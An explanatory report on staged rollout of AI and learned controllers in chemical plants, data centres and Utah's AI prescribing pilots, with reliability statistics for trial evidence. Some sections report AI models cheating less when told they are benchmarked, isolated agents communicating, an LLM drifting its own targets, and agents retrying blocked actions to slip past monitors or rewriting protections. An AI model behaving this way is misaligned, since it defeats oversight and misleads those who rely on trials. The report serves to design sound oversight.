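Borouge, a petrochemical company, is testing a broader system from Honeywell at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. The companies describe the project as the industry's first use of AI for autonomous operations, but it was still a proof of concept when last reported.

In January 2026, after trials in live production the year before, Borouge announced that the system could raise efficiency by up to 20%, cut downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) presents these figures as potential indicated by the results, so they are not yet measured savings. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. Across several pilots, it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. Borouge still planned further demonstrations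 before deciding how widely to use the system.

Honeywell's Experion Cognition handles abnormal situations, whereas the ENEOS policy continuously controls a process. One Experion Cognition program looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted while still giving plausible readings, and another looks for unusual patterns across the process. A small language model converts the plant's written procedures into automated instructions. According to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), process experts verify every situation before operators can use it, and the system does not invent procedures while the plant is running. Honeywell also keeps the software separate from the core control system.

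The software can take some actions in closed loop, such as replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. This would help if the sensor was faulty. But if the software wrongly classified a true reading as a fault, the control loop would act on a false value. At the fired heater described earlier, a true high reading looked like a sensor fault, so such a replacement could have hidden the overheating.

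Other companies are testing parts of the same system. Chevron uses its alarm guidance, and ADNOC Gas tried the programs for sensor faults and process anomalies in late 2025.

### Data-centre cooling

Google made a similar change from advice to direct control in its data centres some years earlier. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that machine-learning recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Its engineers had compared results with the recommendations switched on and off, which is a more direct test than a comparison with past years.

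By 2018, Google's system was controlling the cooling directly, partly because carrying out its recommendations had taken operators too much effort. Every five minutes, it chose actions that its neural networks predicted would save energy within safety limits. It discarded actions with low estimated confidence, and the local control system checked the rest again before carrying them out. Operators could switch back to the ordinary automatic rules at any time. Google restricted the system to a narrow operating range and reported energy savings of about 30%.

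DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane later tested reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, and in 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%. These savings are smaller than Google's, which suggests that the saving at one site is a poor predictor of the saving at the next. Because the buildings and baselines differ from Google's, the smaller figures do not show that the method had become worse.

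Not all AI control of buildings has moved to closed loop since then. In October 2026 Honeywell Technologies launched an AI system for running buildings, which it had tested at Nvidia's headquarters. The company's chief technology officer said that people would run it for now (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*).

### Rollout rules and missing failures

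The table compares how the companies introduced these systems.

| Site | Latest reported stage | Who carries out the moves | Steps before or during rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials | Routine use, 2026 | Controller | Simulator, engineering review, six months of manual entry, then closed loop within fixed limits |
| Fadhili | In service and under evaluation, October 2025 | Controller | Simulator, reliability assessment, then three phases |
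| Evonik Oxeno | In use, November 2026 | Operator | Simulation checked against plant data, then a dashboard |
| Borouge | Proof of concept, June 2026 | Operator or software, depending on the action | Experts verify each situation in advance |
| Google data centres | Direct control, 2018 | Controller | Recommendations, then direct control in a narrow range |

ENEOS Materials followed the usual commissioning sequence most closely. None of the companies announced a numerical test for moving from one stage to the next, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the stages were.

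The announcements do not describe any abandoned projects either. Companies have more reason to publicise a success than a controller they removed. If 20 plants tried learned controllers and only the five that kept them made announcements, the public record would look the same as if only five had tried and all had succeeded. These cases show that learned controllers can work in a plant, but not how often they fail.

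### A language model over a simulated column

Researchers have less reason to hide bad results from a simulation study. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested whether a large language model could supervise a simulated distillation column, and reported several results that count against the idea.

The study used Column A, a standard simulated column with 40 stages. The lighter component should make up 99% of the top product and 1% of the bottom product. These two purities are unusually hard to control together. When a controller uses steam to hold the bottom product steady, reflux has about a thirty-sixth of the effect on the top product that it would otherwise have, compared with half on the Wood-Berry column.

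Every five minutes, a program gave the language model the current measurements, and the model replied with two purity targets and a reason for them. Fixed rules rejected impossible targets and gave the model up to two chances to revise them. Lower-level controllers then steered the process toward the accepted targets, so the language model never moved a valve directly. Most tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose weights are public.

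Rosenthal compared four arrangements at the column's normal operating point. Each run lasted an hour, with a disturbance after five minutes. The score is the purity error accumulated over the hour, so lower is better. An average error of one percentage point would score 0.6. For the language model, the table gives the median of ten runs.

| Disturbance | PID alone | MPC alone | Language model over MPC | Language model over PID |
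|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed flow up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| Feed flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
| Lighter component in feed up 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Lighter component in feed down 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

When the language model adjusted the targets of the PID loops, the error was 1.8 to 8.2 times that of the same loops alone in every disturbance test. The loops alone kept fixed targets that were already correct, while the language model kept changing them. It also made the MPC worse in three of four tests and improved it in the other.

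The results were better when the column started away from its targets. Rosenthal tested 16 other operating points and compared the 95th percentile of the errors, which is close to the worst case. When the column had to reach its targets, this error was 58.6 with the language model over MPC and 162.1 with MPC alone. The MPC's linear model was inaccurate that far from the targets, and changing the targets along the way helped. When the column was already on target and only had to reject a disturbance, the error was 3.90 with the language model and 0.38 with MPC alone.

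The favourable score may partly reflect which runs did not collapse, since about 416 of the 800 runs that had to reach the targets did. The study also did not include an MPC that changes its model with the operating point, the conventional remedy for this problem.

### What the safety gate caught

At some operating points, when a disturbance made the column's purity drift, the language model changed its target to match. This happened in six of ten runs in one set, and in one case the share of the lighter component in the bottom product moved towards 69% instead of 1%. The model had been instructed to minimise the error, but the instructions didn't make clear that the original targets were fixed. Adding one instruction reduced the failures from six to none in ten new runs.

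Rosenthal also tested a safety gate, similar to the safety filters described earlier. Before accepting a proposal, the gate copied the simulated column and ran the copy 30 minutes ahead. If the copy broke any of nine limits, the gate rejected the proposal and used the last accepted target. In the set with six failures, the gate cut the 95th percentile of the error from 11.5 to 0.77.

However, the gate limited the drift without reversing it. Each early step away from the target looked safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. The last accepted target had already drifted by the time the gate rejected a proposal. A gate that checks each move separately can accept a series of moves that engineers would reject as a whole. Comparing each proposal with the original specification, as well as with the limits, would catch the drift earlier.

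The gate rejected 590 of 1,839 proposals. In 318 cases, it replaced an off-target proposal with the correct target. In another 221, it rejected the correct target and put the same target back. The remaining 51 each ended its run because they came at the first decision, when there was no earlier target to use.

Most of the rejections occurred because the target for the top product, 99%, was also the gate's upper limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, this stopped all 50 runs before they had properly begun. The overshoots were at most 0.063 percentage points, so a target of 98.9% would probably have avoided nearly all of these rejections. A default target for the first decision would have prevented the runs from ending.

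A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, also handled disturbances worse than MPC alone, though its error was only about 1.7 to 2 times MPC's. Rosenthal recommends keeping MPC for routine control and using a language model, with a gate, only when the plant needs new targets. This resembles Sakura's rule at ENEOS Materials of leaving effective controllers in place.

The gate may do worse on a real column than these mixed results suggest. In the simulation, it predicted the column's behavior with an exact copy of the simulated column, but on a real column it would have to use an imperfect model.

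## What a trial run without failures proves

ENEOS Materials kept its learned policy after a 35-day run with no manual takeover and no off-spec product. Every staged rollout relies on similar reasoning, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The controller had no failures during the trial.
2. If it had failed, someone would have noticed.
3. Conditions in later service will resemble those in the trial.
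4. The controller will stay the same.
5. Therefore, its failure rate in service will be low.

Even if all four premises are true, the length of the trial determines how low a failure rate the plant can claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of r failures per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

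P = e^(−r × n)

A controller that fails once per 1,000 hours on average has a 43% chance of getting through 840 hours (35 days) without a failure, so a clean trial of that length is weak evidence against such a rate. To find the rates that the trial does count strongly against, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−r × n) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a controller completes n trial runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is at most about 3/n per run. If the rate were higher, the controller would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the trial.

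| Running time without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 840 hours (35 days) | One per 280 hours |
| 8,766 hours (1 year) | One per 2,900 hours |
| 35,064 hours (4 years) | One per 11,700 hours |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | One per 100,000 hours |

After 35 days without a failure, the controller might still fail about every 12 days. The four-year row assumes continuous running, but the ENEOS column has stopped for maintenance, so the row slightly overstates the evidence from that column. If a trial has one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the trial must be 58% longer to support the same claim.

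The 95% is the probability that such a trial would expose a bad controller. It is not the probability that this controller is good, which also depends on what engineers believed before the trial. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares these two kinds of confidence and describes their meanings as radically different. Suppose a controller fails on average either every 280 hours or every 10,000 hours. If engineers initially give the worse rate a 20% chance, 840 hours without a failure reduce that chance to 1.3%. If they start at 80%, the same trial reduces it to 18%.

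A clean record also says less about a long future than about a short one. For an assessor who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely,

chance of no failure in the next m hours = n / (n + m)

After 840 hours without a failure, the chance of another 840 without one is 50%, and the chance of a full year without one is 9%. These figures come from a starting assumption that is pessimistic for a controller that engineers have already tested in simulation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the same pattern under more careful assumptions. As the future period grows relative to the past one, confidence falls toward the probability that the software has no faults at all.

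This favours extending a trial in steps. By the formula above, 840 hours without a failure justify 90% confidence that the next 93 will also be free of failures, and each such period then justifies the same confidence in a slightly longer one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on self-driving cars that links the stages of a rollout to growing confidence in this way.

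### The rate that designers may assume

HSE does not let a plant claim a failure rate lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system. IEC 61511, the main functional safety standard for process plants, sets the same limit, both in the text of IEC (2003) and in a later wording that the safety consultancy Kenexis quotes.

A plant would therefore need to run for 34 years without a failure to demonstrate a rate that its designers may assume without any trial. The bound from 840 hours is about 360 times that rate, and the bound from four years is still more than 8 times that rate.

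Designers can make this assumption about ordinary loops because plants have so many of them. Ed Marszal, who runs Kenexis, considers one dangerous failure per loop every ten years pessimistic for hardware, because a small plant with 100 loops would then have ten a year, which is more than he thinks plants see. He still accepts the figure, partly because it leaves room for human error, such as someone putting a loop in manual. Designers who want to claim a better rate have to build and maintain the controller to the standard's requirements for safety systems.

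The same 100 loops accumulate 34 years of combined running in about four months. A learned policy that runs on only one column has no other units to add to its record. A company could pool a year of records from 34 columns, but only if the columns and their policies were similar enough that a failure on one would be evidence about the others.

### Why plants also rely on independent protection

Independent protection lets a plant replace one claim that it can't test with two that it can. Suppose a controller has run for four years without a dangerous failure, so the bound on its rate is one per 11,700 hours. Suppose also that the trip has worked in 300 realistic tests. By the rule of three, it fails on at most about one demand in 100. If the two fail independently,

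combined rate = (1 / 11,700) × (1 / 100) = 1 per 1,170,000 hours

This is about one accident in 133 years. To demonstrate the same rate by running the controller without a trip, the plant would need 3.5 million clean hours, or 400 years. (Since each bound has 95% confidence, the combined claim has at least 90%.)

The trial is still necessary even with the trip in place. If the controller has run for only 35 days without a failure, then by the same calculation accidents could still happen as often as once every 3.2 years.

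The multiplication fails if one fault can disable both layers, so IEC requires designers to assess faults that the control system and the protection could share. When an ordinary control system itself serves as protection, the standard lets designers assume that it reduces a risk by a factor of at most ten. They must also consider that part of the same system may have caused the problem.

ENEOS followed the same principle. Sakura said that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier", as Control Global reports.

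### Failures that nobody records

The calculations so far assume that staff notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d, the bound becomes

r = 3 / (d × n)

If half the failures go unnoticed, 840 hours with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates above one per 140 hours. Staff therefore need to agree before the trial what counts as a failure. If they count only off-spec product, they can miss a controller that twice drove a valve to its limit before the process recovered.

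An intervention can also hide whether a failure would have occurred without it. Salako and Muhammad examine software in a self-driving car that can either allow a planned move or intervene. If the software brakes and no accident follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation, and the answer depends on the simulation.

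Operators create the same problem in a plant. If an operator trims the reflux before a temperature reaches its alarm, the trial record shows no alarm for that shift. An engineer could simulate the process from the moment the operator stepped in, leaving the controller in charge, to see whether the temperature would have reached the alarm. The limits around a controller can also hide failures. If a rate limit blocks a dangerous move, the process stays normal, but the engineers should still count the move as a failure of the policy.

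The type of failure also matters. The car's software can miss a hazard or react to a harmless situation, with very different consequences. Salako and Muhammad show that if the records list failures without their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. A plant log entry that reads only "controller off, 20 minutes" also omits the type of failure.

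### Seasons, start-ups and wear

An hour of steady running resembles the hour before it, so 840 hours are not 840 separate tests. It is often more informative to count the occasions on which the controller could have failed. If each occasion carries the same independent probability of failure p, the bound after k clean occasions satisfies

(1 − p)^k = 0.05

If a column restarts once a year and the controller has handled all four restarts in four years, the controller could still fail on up to 53% of restarts. It would take about 60 restarts without a failure to lower this bound to 5%. A condition that lasts one week a year, such as severe frost, occurs for only 672 hours in four years. The bound for that condition is therefore one failure per 224 hours, even though the bound for the whole period is one per 11,700.

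Assessors can also underestimate how strongly test results depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if an assessor doubts that the results are independent, a very long run of successes can eventually reduce cautious confidence in a low failure rate. An unreliable system whose successes come in streaks could produce the same run. Confidence cannot fall in this way if the software has some chance of being free of faults, as a very simple reactor protection system does. It is much harder to argue that a large neural network might be free of faults.

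The 35-day run at ENEOS tested the policy only in winter, and a longer trial later covered the other seasons. Plants that cannot wait a year need some way to apply evidence from one season to another.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a method for assessing a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The method finds the lowest confidence that could result from any set of detailed beliefs consistent with these statements. In the example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones. Additional winter driving helps less and less because it cannot remove the doubt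 about whether summer is more dangerous.

The ratio of 1,000 to 120 depends on those starting beliefs, so a plant cannot simply apply it to a column. The belief that the new season is no worse may also be hard to defend. In summer there is no snow, but the cooling water for the column's condenser can be warmer. Engineers could instead list what changes between the seasons and deliberately test the controller on the changes that matter.

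Equipment wear makes the assumption of a constant failure rate less reliable. Valves begin to stick, heat exchangers foul and catalysts lose activity, so a controller that is safe on clean equipment may fail in the fourth year of a run. A trial soon after a major shutdown tests the controller only while the equipment is in its best condition. The plant can repeat parts of the trial later, when the equipment is more worn.

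The controller itself must also stay the same. When engineers retrain a policy after a failure, they cannot simply add the old version's failure-free hours to the new version's. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work, so their example does not show how much the old hours should count after retraining.

### How MPC and neural policies fail in new conditions

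A linear MPC and a neural policy can both complete their trials without failures and still pose different risks in conditions the trials did not cover.

With a linear controller, engineers can often calculate in advance which changes it can tolerate. Take a simple controller that corrects the whole error in one move and waits for the full effect before it moves again:

new error = (1 − actual gain / assumed gain) × old error

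Suppose the controller is designed for a gain of 2 °C per percent of valve opening, and starts with an error of 4 °C. If the actual gain is 3, the error goes to −2, 1 and −0.5, and soon disappears. If the gain is 5, the error goes to −6 and then 9, and keeps growing. It also grows if the gain has the wrong sign. The controller therefore works as long as the actual gain has the expected sign and stays below twice the design value, even in untested weather.

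Engineers usually have no such formula for a neural policy. A network trained on outdoor temperatures between −5 and 35 °C will still produce a valve position at −15 °C, but good behavior at −5 °C gives little assurance that this position is sensible. Bloor and colleagues also note that the usual equations for process uncertainty describe disturbances within a known model structure and do not cover errors in the structure itself. A policy trained on many simulated disturbances may therefore never have met such an error.

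But a real MPC is much less predictable than the simple controller above. Its rule changes whenever a variable reaches a limit. The crude oil controller at Ras Tanura had 18 manipulated variables. Each can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so there are 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, combinations. A trial can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Small errors in several gains can also make an MPC push in the wrong direction, as on the Wood-Berry column. Rosenthal's simulated MPC performed badly far from its usual operating point.

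Learned policies sometimes perform better when the model is inaccurate. Bloor and colleagues describe work on bioprocesses in which a policy trained on an approximate model, then adapted to the true process, outperformed an MPC with a nonlinear model. But the policy had the advantage of learning from the process itself, which a plant's operators may not want to allow.

A learned policy differs from a conventional controller most in how hard its failures are to foresee. The two differ less in how much damage a failure does, because engineers can put the same valve limits and trips around either one. Engineers can also make a small policy's failures easier to foresee by calculating its actions across a grid of states. Five measurements at ten levels each give only 100,000 states to check, but 50 measurements give 10⁵⁰, so engineers have to choose which states to test.

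### Searching for failures in simulation

DEPLOY-RL, the method by Jang and colleagues whose deployment contract specifies a fallback, chooses those tests automatically. It searches for the conditions in which a policy begins to fail, so a plant does not have to wait for them to occur.

The search takes place in a simulator that can add sensor noise, delays and drift. Each simulated run receives a score:

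score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time / length of run)

Tail risk measures how bad the worst cases are. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. After the first 50 runs, a statistical model estimates the score in untested conditions and the uncertainty of each estimate. The next run uses conditions that are likely to occur in service and where the estimated score is close to 0.8 and the uncertainty is large. The engineers would learn less from runs in conditions that are obviously safe or hopeless.

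A neural network called the certifier then uses the search results to estimate p, the risk that the policy is unsafe, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions in the contract, of which 70% are normal and 30% are stressful.

The certifier can be wrong, so the team calibrates it on 500 other policies. They run each of these in fresh simulated conditions to find out whether it is unsafe. A safe policy gets an error of 0, and an unsafe one gets 1 − p, which is large if the certifier wrongly considered it safe. The team sorts the 500 errors and takes the 451st smallest as a safety margin, q. The decision rule is:

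- deploy the policy if p + q is at most 0.05
- refuse it if p is above 0.05
- abstain in all other cases, and run the fallback

The rule deploys an unsafe policy only if the certifier gave it a p of at most 0.05 − q. The certifier's error, 1 − p, is then at least 0.95 + q, which is far above q. If the new policy comes from the same population as the 500, the certifier's error on it exceeds q at most 10% of the time, so the chance that the policy is both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%.

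This is weaker than a guarantee that 90% of deployed policies are safe. If the rule deployed 40 out of 100 policies and 10 of those were unsafe, it would meet the guarantee even though a quarter of the deployed policies were unsafe. The definition of "safe" is also lenient. A run in the papermaking simulator lasts eight hours, so a policy that fails in 5% of runs fails about once per 160 hours. However, many of these runs are deliberately stressful, and a low score does not necessarily mean an accident.

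The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- The new policy must be comparable to the calibration policies. If a plant trains 50 policies and submits the one with the best results, this condition may fail.
- The conditions that determine whether a calibration policy is safe must be separate from those in the search.
- The certifier must stay fixed and must not have trained on the calibration policies or the new one.
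- The contract must describe the conditions that the plant will actually meet.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. They had checked the paper mill simulation against production records. The table shows the "false-go" rate (the share of deployed policies that turned out to be unsafe) and the share of policies that received a definite decision.

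| Test | False-go rate | Definite decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Papermaking | 3.7% | 89.8% |
| Tennessee Eastman | 5.1% | 87.2% |
| Average of both | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Best competing method, average | 8.6% | 79.8% |

Abstaining contributed most to this result. When the team removed that option, the false-go rate rose to 16.4%. The search needed 152 simulated runs. Two of the other methods needed 280 to 320, but a third, which also searches near the boundary, needed only 185.

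The fallback was a robust MPC, a type designed to tolerate model errors, with limits 15% tighter than usual. A robust MPC in the same comparison had a false-go rate of 11.2%. Abstaining may therefore leave the process under a controller that would itself fail a strict test.

The false-go rate rose when service conditions differed from the contract, from 4.4% to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and to 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Repeated recalibration reduced the rate at 30% mismatch to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues call their guarantees "simulator-relative" and recommend that plants also check the simulator and run the policy in prediction mode.

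The method therefore complements a plant trial. The simulator can produce 200 sensor faults in an afternoon, while the real column may have two in a year. The trial can reveal that the simulator is wrong, which simulated runs alone cannot do.

### Controllers that can recognise a test

A policy that moves two valves can hardly distinguish a trial from normal service, because its inputs are temperatures, flows and levels, none of which indicates whether engineers are watching. Nothing in its training would lead it to behave differently in a trial either. A closed-loop trial on the real column is therefore direct evidence of how the policy will behave in later service under the same conditions.

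This may not hold for a large language model, which can detect clues about a test in its instructions or surroundings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness of being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did (as summarised in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

A model's awareness that it is being tested does not by itself invalidate a trial. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this awareness from any change in behaviour it causes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post, reports a small and tentative experiment on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. When the model was told that a task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour, the share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the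 previous version, Fable 5.1, whose share went from 57% to 53%.

If a controller behaves like this, being on trial is itself a condition that affects its behaviour, and that condition is absent in later service. The rule of three then gives an upper bound only on the failure rate in trials the controller recognises. A thousand more trial hours without a failure would lower that bound but give no information about the failure rate in service. Passing several stages would not help either if the controller recognised each one as a test.

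Engineers would first have to show that the controller behaves the same with and without signs of a test, for example by running it on matched tasks that differ only in those signs. They could also keep the trial's monitoring and limits in place afterwards, so that fewer signs mark the start of normal service.

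## Which rules hold for AI systems outside the plant

Most AI systems don't control plant equipment, but an organisation that introduces one often faces the same problem as a plant with a new controller. It is about to let a system that nobody fully understands make decisions that affect something people depend on.

Few of the plant's rules require anyone to understand the controller, which is a reason to borrow them. A rate limit slows a wrong move whether the cause is a bad model, a failed sensor or a poorly trained network, and a trip with its own sensor shuts the unit down in all three cases. Plants developed these rules for MPCs whose moves even engineers struggle to explain, and ENEOS Materials used largely the same rules for its learned policy.

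The rules also make it easier to accept something new. In Sha and colleagues' account, a line manager blocked a better control program over a worry that a staged trial with a working fallback would have addressed. Hospitals and software companies can easily borrow what chemical plants learned from accidents, rather than learning it from accidents of their own.

### Five conditions behind the rules

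Some of the rules work only because of what a plant is like.

Limits on moves depend on a short, known list of actions. An engineer can cap a steam valve at 60% and calculate the largest temperature rise that could result, because the controller can adjust nothing else. A software agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, has no such list. Even with only 20 permitted commands, it can issue about ten trillion (20¹⁰) different sequences of ten. If one of those commands runs programs the agent has written, it can do nearly anything its account allows.

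A ban on particular commands misses any that the engineers didn't think of. They can still limit which accounts, files and networks the agent can reach, and how much money it can access. They also have to test those limits. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

An operator can override a controller only if the process is slow enough to leave time to act. In the vessel example, the operator had about eight minutes between the alarm and the trip, but a software agent can delete a database before anyone has read the alert. When there is too little time to step in, engineers need to add automatic stops or delay the agent's actions. For example, a company might hold outgoing payments for an hour and keep deleted files for 30 days. These measures give people time to step in,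 but they don't cover actions that nobody thought to delay.

A fallback requires an earlier system that still works. If a company builds a service that nobody offered before, it can only switch the service off if it fails, which is acceptable as long as users can wait. They may be able to wait in the first month but not in the third year, after they have reorganised their work around the service. For a software agent, the previous version of the model is a partial fallback, though it may share the new version's faults. Backups can restore lost files, but nothing can recall an email, so sending one takes the system outside the recoverable region.

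An independent layer that limits harm is what lets a plant start a controller after weeks of trials instead of centuries, provided that the controller and the layer fail independently. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If an agent keeps trying different versions of a blocked action, and the monitor's chance of missing each one is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

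1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

An agent with an administrator's password might search for gaps in a trip or rewrite its logic, which a valve policy cannot do. The rule still holds if the protection runs on separate machines, under accounts the agent cannot access, and stops the agent after a few blocked attempts. Without such protection, the trial is the only evidence that the agent is safe.

Advisory mode depends on supervisors who can tell a bad action from an unfamiliar good one. This is hard even in a plant, as the phone calls from ENEOS operators showed. Supervisors who can't judge an action may still be able to judge its result. For example, a manager who can't read a program can check whether it produces the right invoices. But some results take months to appear, and a hidden security flaw may have no visible effect until someone exploits it.

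Exit tests and reviews of new versions depend much less on these conditions. Any organisation can write down the evidence it needs before giving a system more authority, and keep the system unchanged while collecting that evidence.

### Four systems compared

The table applies the conditions to four systems. The prescribing system is the one in Utah's acne pilot.

| Condition | Policy that moves two valves | Language model that sets plant targets | Software agent with broad computer access | AI that prescribes acne treatment |
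|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known actions | Yes, two valve positions | Yes, if it can write only the targets | No, it can write and run programs | Yes, preapproved treatments |
| Time to step in | Usually minutes | Minutes between decisions | Often seconds | Days, if someone is looking |
| Working predecessor | Manual control or PID loops | The same loops with fixed targets | Staff and backups, for some tasks | Physicians |
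| Independent layer | Alarms and trips | Alarms, trips and the controllers below it | Only if the agent cannot alter it | Partial: a pharmacist can query a prescription, and a patient can stop treatment |
| Supervisors can judge actions | Partly | Partly, by comparing targets with the specification | Often not at the agent's speed | Mostly, one case at a time |

Everything in the plant's rollout carries over to the two-valve policy, which is after all a plant controller.

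Nearly all of it also carries over to the language model that sets targets, because the PID loops and trips beneath the model stay in place. Engineers have to add a check on cumulative drift, since the safety gate in Rosenthal's simulation accepted a series of small steps away from the specification. They also have to watch what else the model can do. If the engineering workstation login it uses to read trend data also lets it change the tuning of the loops, the model belongs in the next column of the table.

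The software agent has a fairly good equivalent of prediction mode. It drafts its changes, and people compare the drafts with what they would have done. Closing the loop is harder. Suppose the agent takes 300 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. An hour of the agent's work then takes two and a half hours to review, so nobody will keep reviewing all of it for long. If only ten of the 300 actions are irreversible, a reviewer can approve those in five minutes, but this again requires a known list of which actions are irreversible.

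A company can supply the list by narrowing the agent's job. An agent that can only read one folder and propose edits to it meets most of the conditions, but it no longer has the broad access that made many buyers want it.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

An AI that prescribes acne treatments is the closest match to plant practice outside a plant. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah that lets its AI issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with an app. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system handles only topical treatments and can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. This restricts what the AI can prescribe in the same way that an input limit restricts how far a controller can move a valve.

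The company publishes its stages, and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the minimum length of the first two.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Nearest plant stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Advisory mode |
| Two, at least eight weeks | Up to the 500th | Review every case afterwards | Closed loop, with engineers watching |
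| Three | Later patients | Review a sample afterwards | Routine service with monitoring |

Accounts differ on how often physicians review cases. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in stage two and a weekly sample in stage three. In its own post, as ABC News quotes it, the company promises a review "at least weekly" in stage two and a 10% sample each month in stage three, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. The company also says two physicians approve each prescription in stage one, while ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one.

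To pass the pilot's exit tests, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The minimum lengths keep the company from rushing through 100 patients in a weekend, and it must also meet the patient counts and targets before moving on. None of the plants with learned controllers announced exit tests this definite.

Suppose a test requires the AI to reach at least 95 agreements in the first 100 cases. If its true agreement rate were 90%, it would pass only about 6% of the time. At 96%, roughly the rate Nolla Health already reports from earlier use, it would pass 79% of the time. The test therefore separates a mediocre system from a good one fairly well.

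However, it counts a dispute over the strength of a cream the same as a prescription for something the patient is allergic to. Physicians who see the AI's proposal before forming their own view may also agree too readily. The company could measure this by having some of them write a prescription before seeing the AI's.

The test for adverse events is weaker. If one patient in 200 would have a serious reaction, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 has one, and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 does. By the rule of three, if 500 patients have no serious reaction, we can conclude only that fewer than one in 167 will have one. These numbers are tolerable mostly because acne creams are unlikely to cause a serious reaction in the first place.

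In stage three, physicians will catch few individual mistakes by reviewing a 10% sample. If the AI wrote 20 wrong prescriptions in a month, they would find two on average, with a 12% chance of finding none. They would also see any mistake that caused a reported side effect, so the errors most likely to persist are those that don't cause one, such as prescribing a cream that does nothing.

Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the app refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor as its fallback, and that patients can message a physician at any time. Unlike the operators of the ENEOS column, these physicians stay in practice, because most patients still come to them. They would struggle to cope if the company withdrew the app after signing up 50,000 patients who all needed refills in the same month. Plant engineers would want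 to know in advance how many patients the physicians could take on.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) resembles a plant's management of change. The permission lasts twelve months, and any amendment to the safety protocol needs written approval signed by the company and both state offices. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. Whether a retrained model counts as an amendment depends on how precisely the protocol defines the system.

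Sara Gerke, a law professor whom ASCO AI in Oncology interviewed, points out that in such a contract Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

### When review after the fact counts

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives its scope as 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class is good practice because it keeps 250 easy renewals of one drug from being counted as evidence about another. Similarly, a plant should not count hours run in summer as evidence of how a controller handles frost. Even if physicians find no failures in the first 250 renewals,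 the upper bound on the failure rate for that class is still 1.2%.

Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter asking the state to suspend that pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the 14 board members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen complains more generally that human review in staged pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

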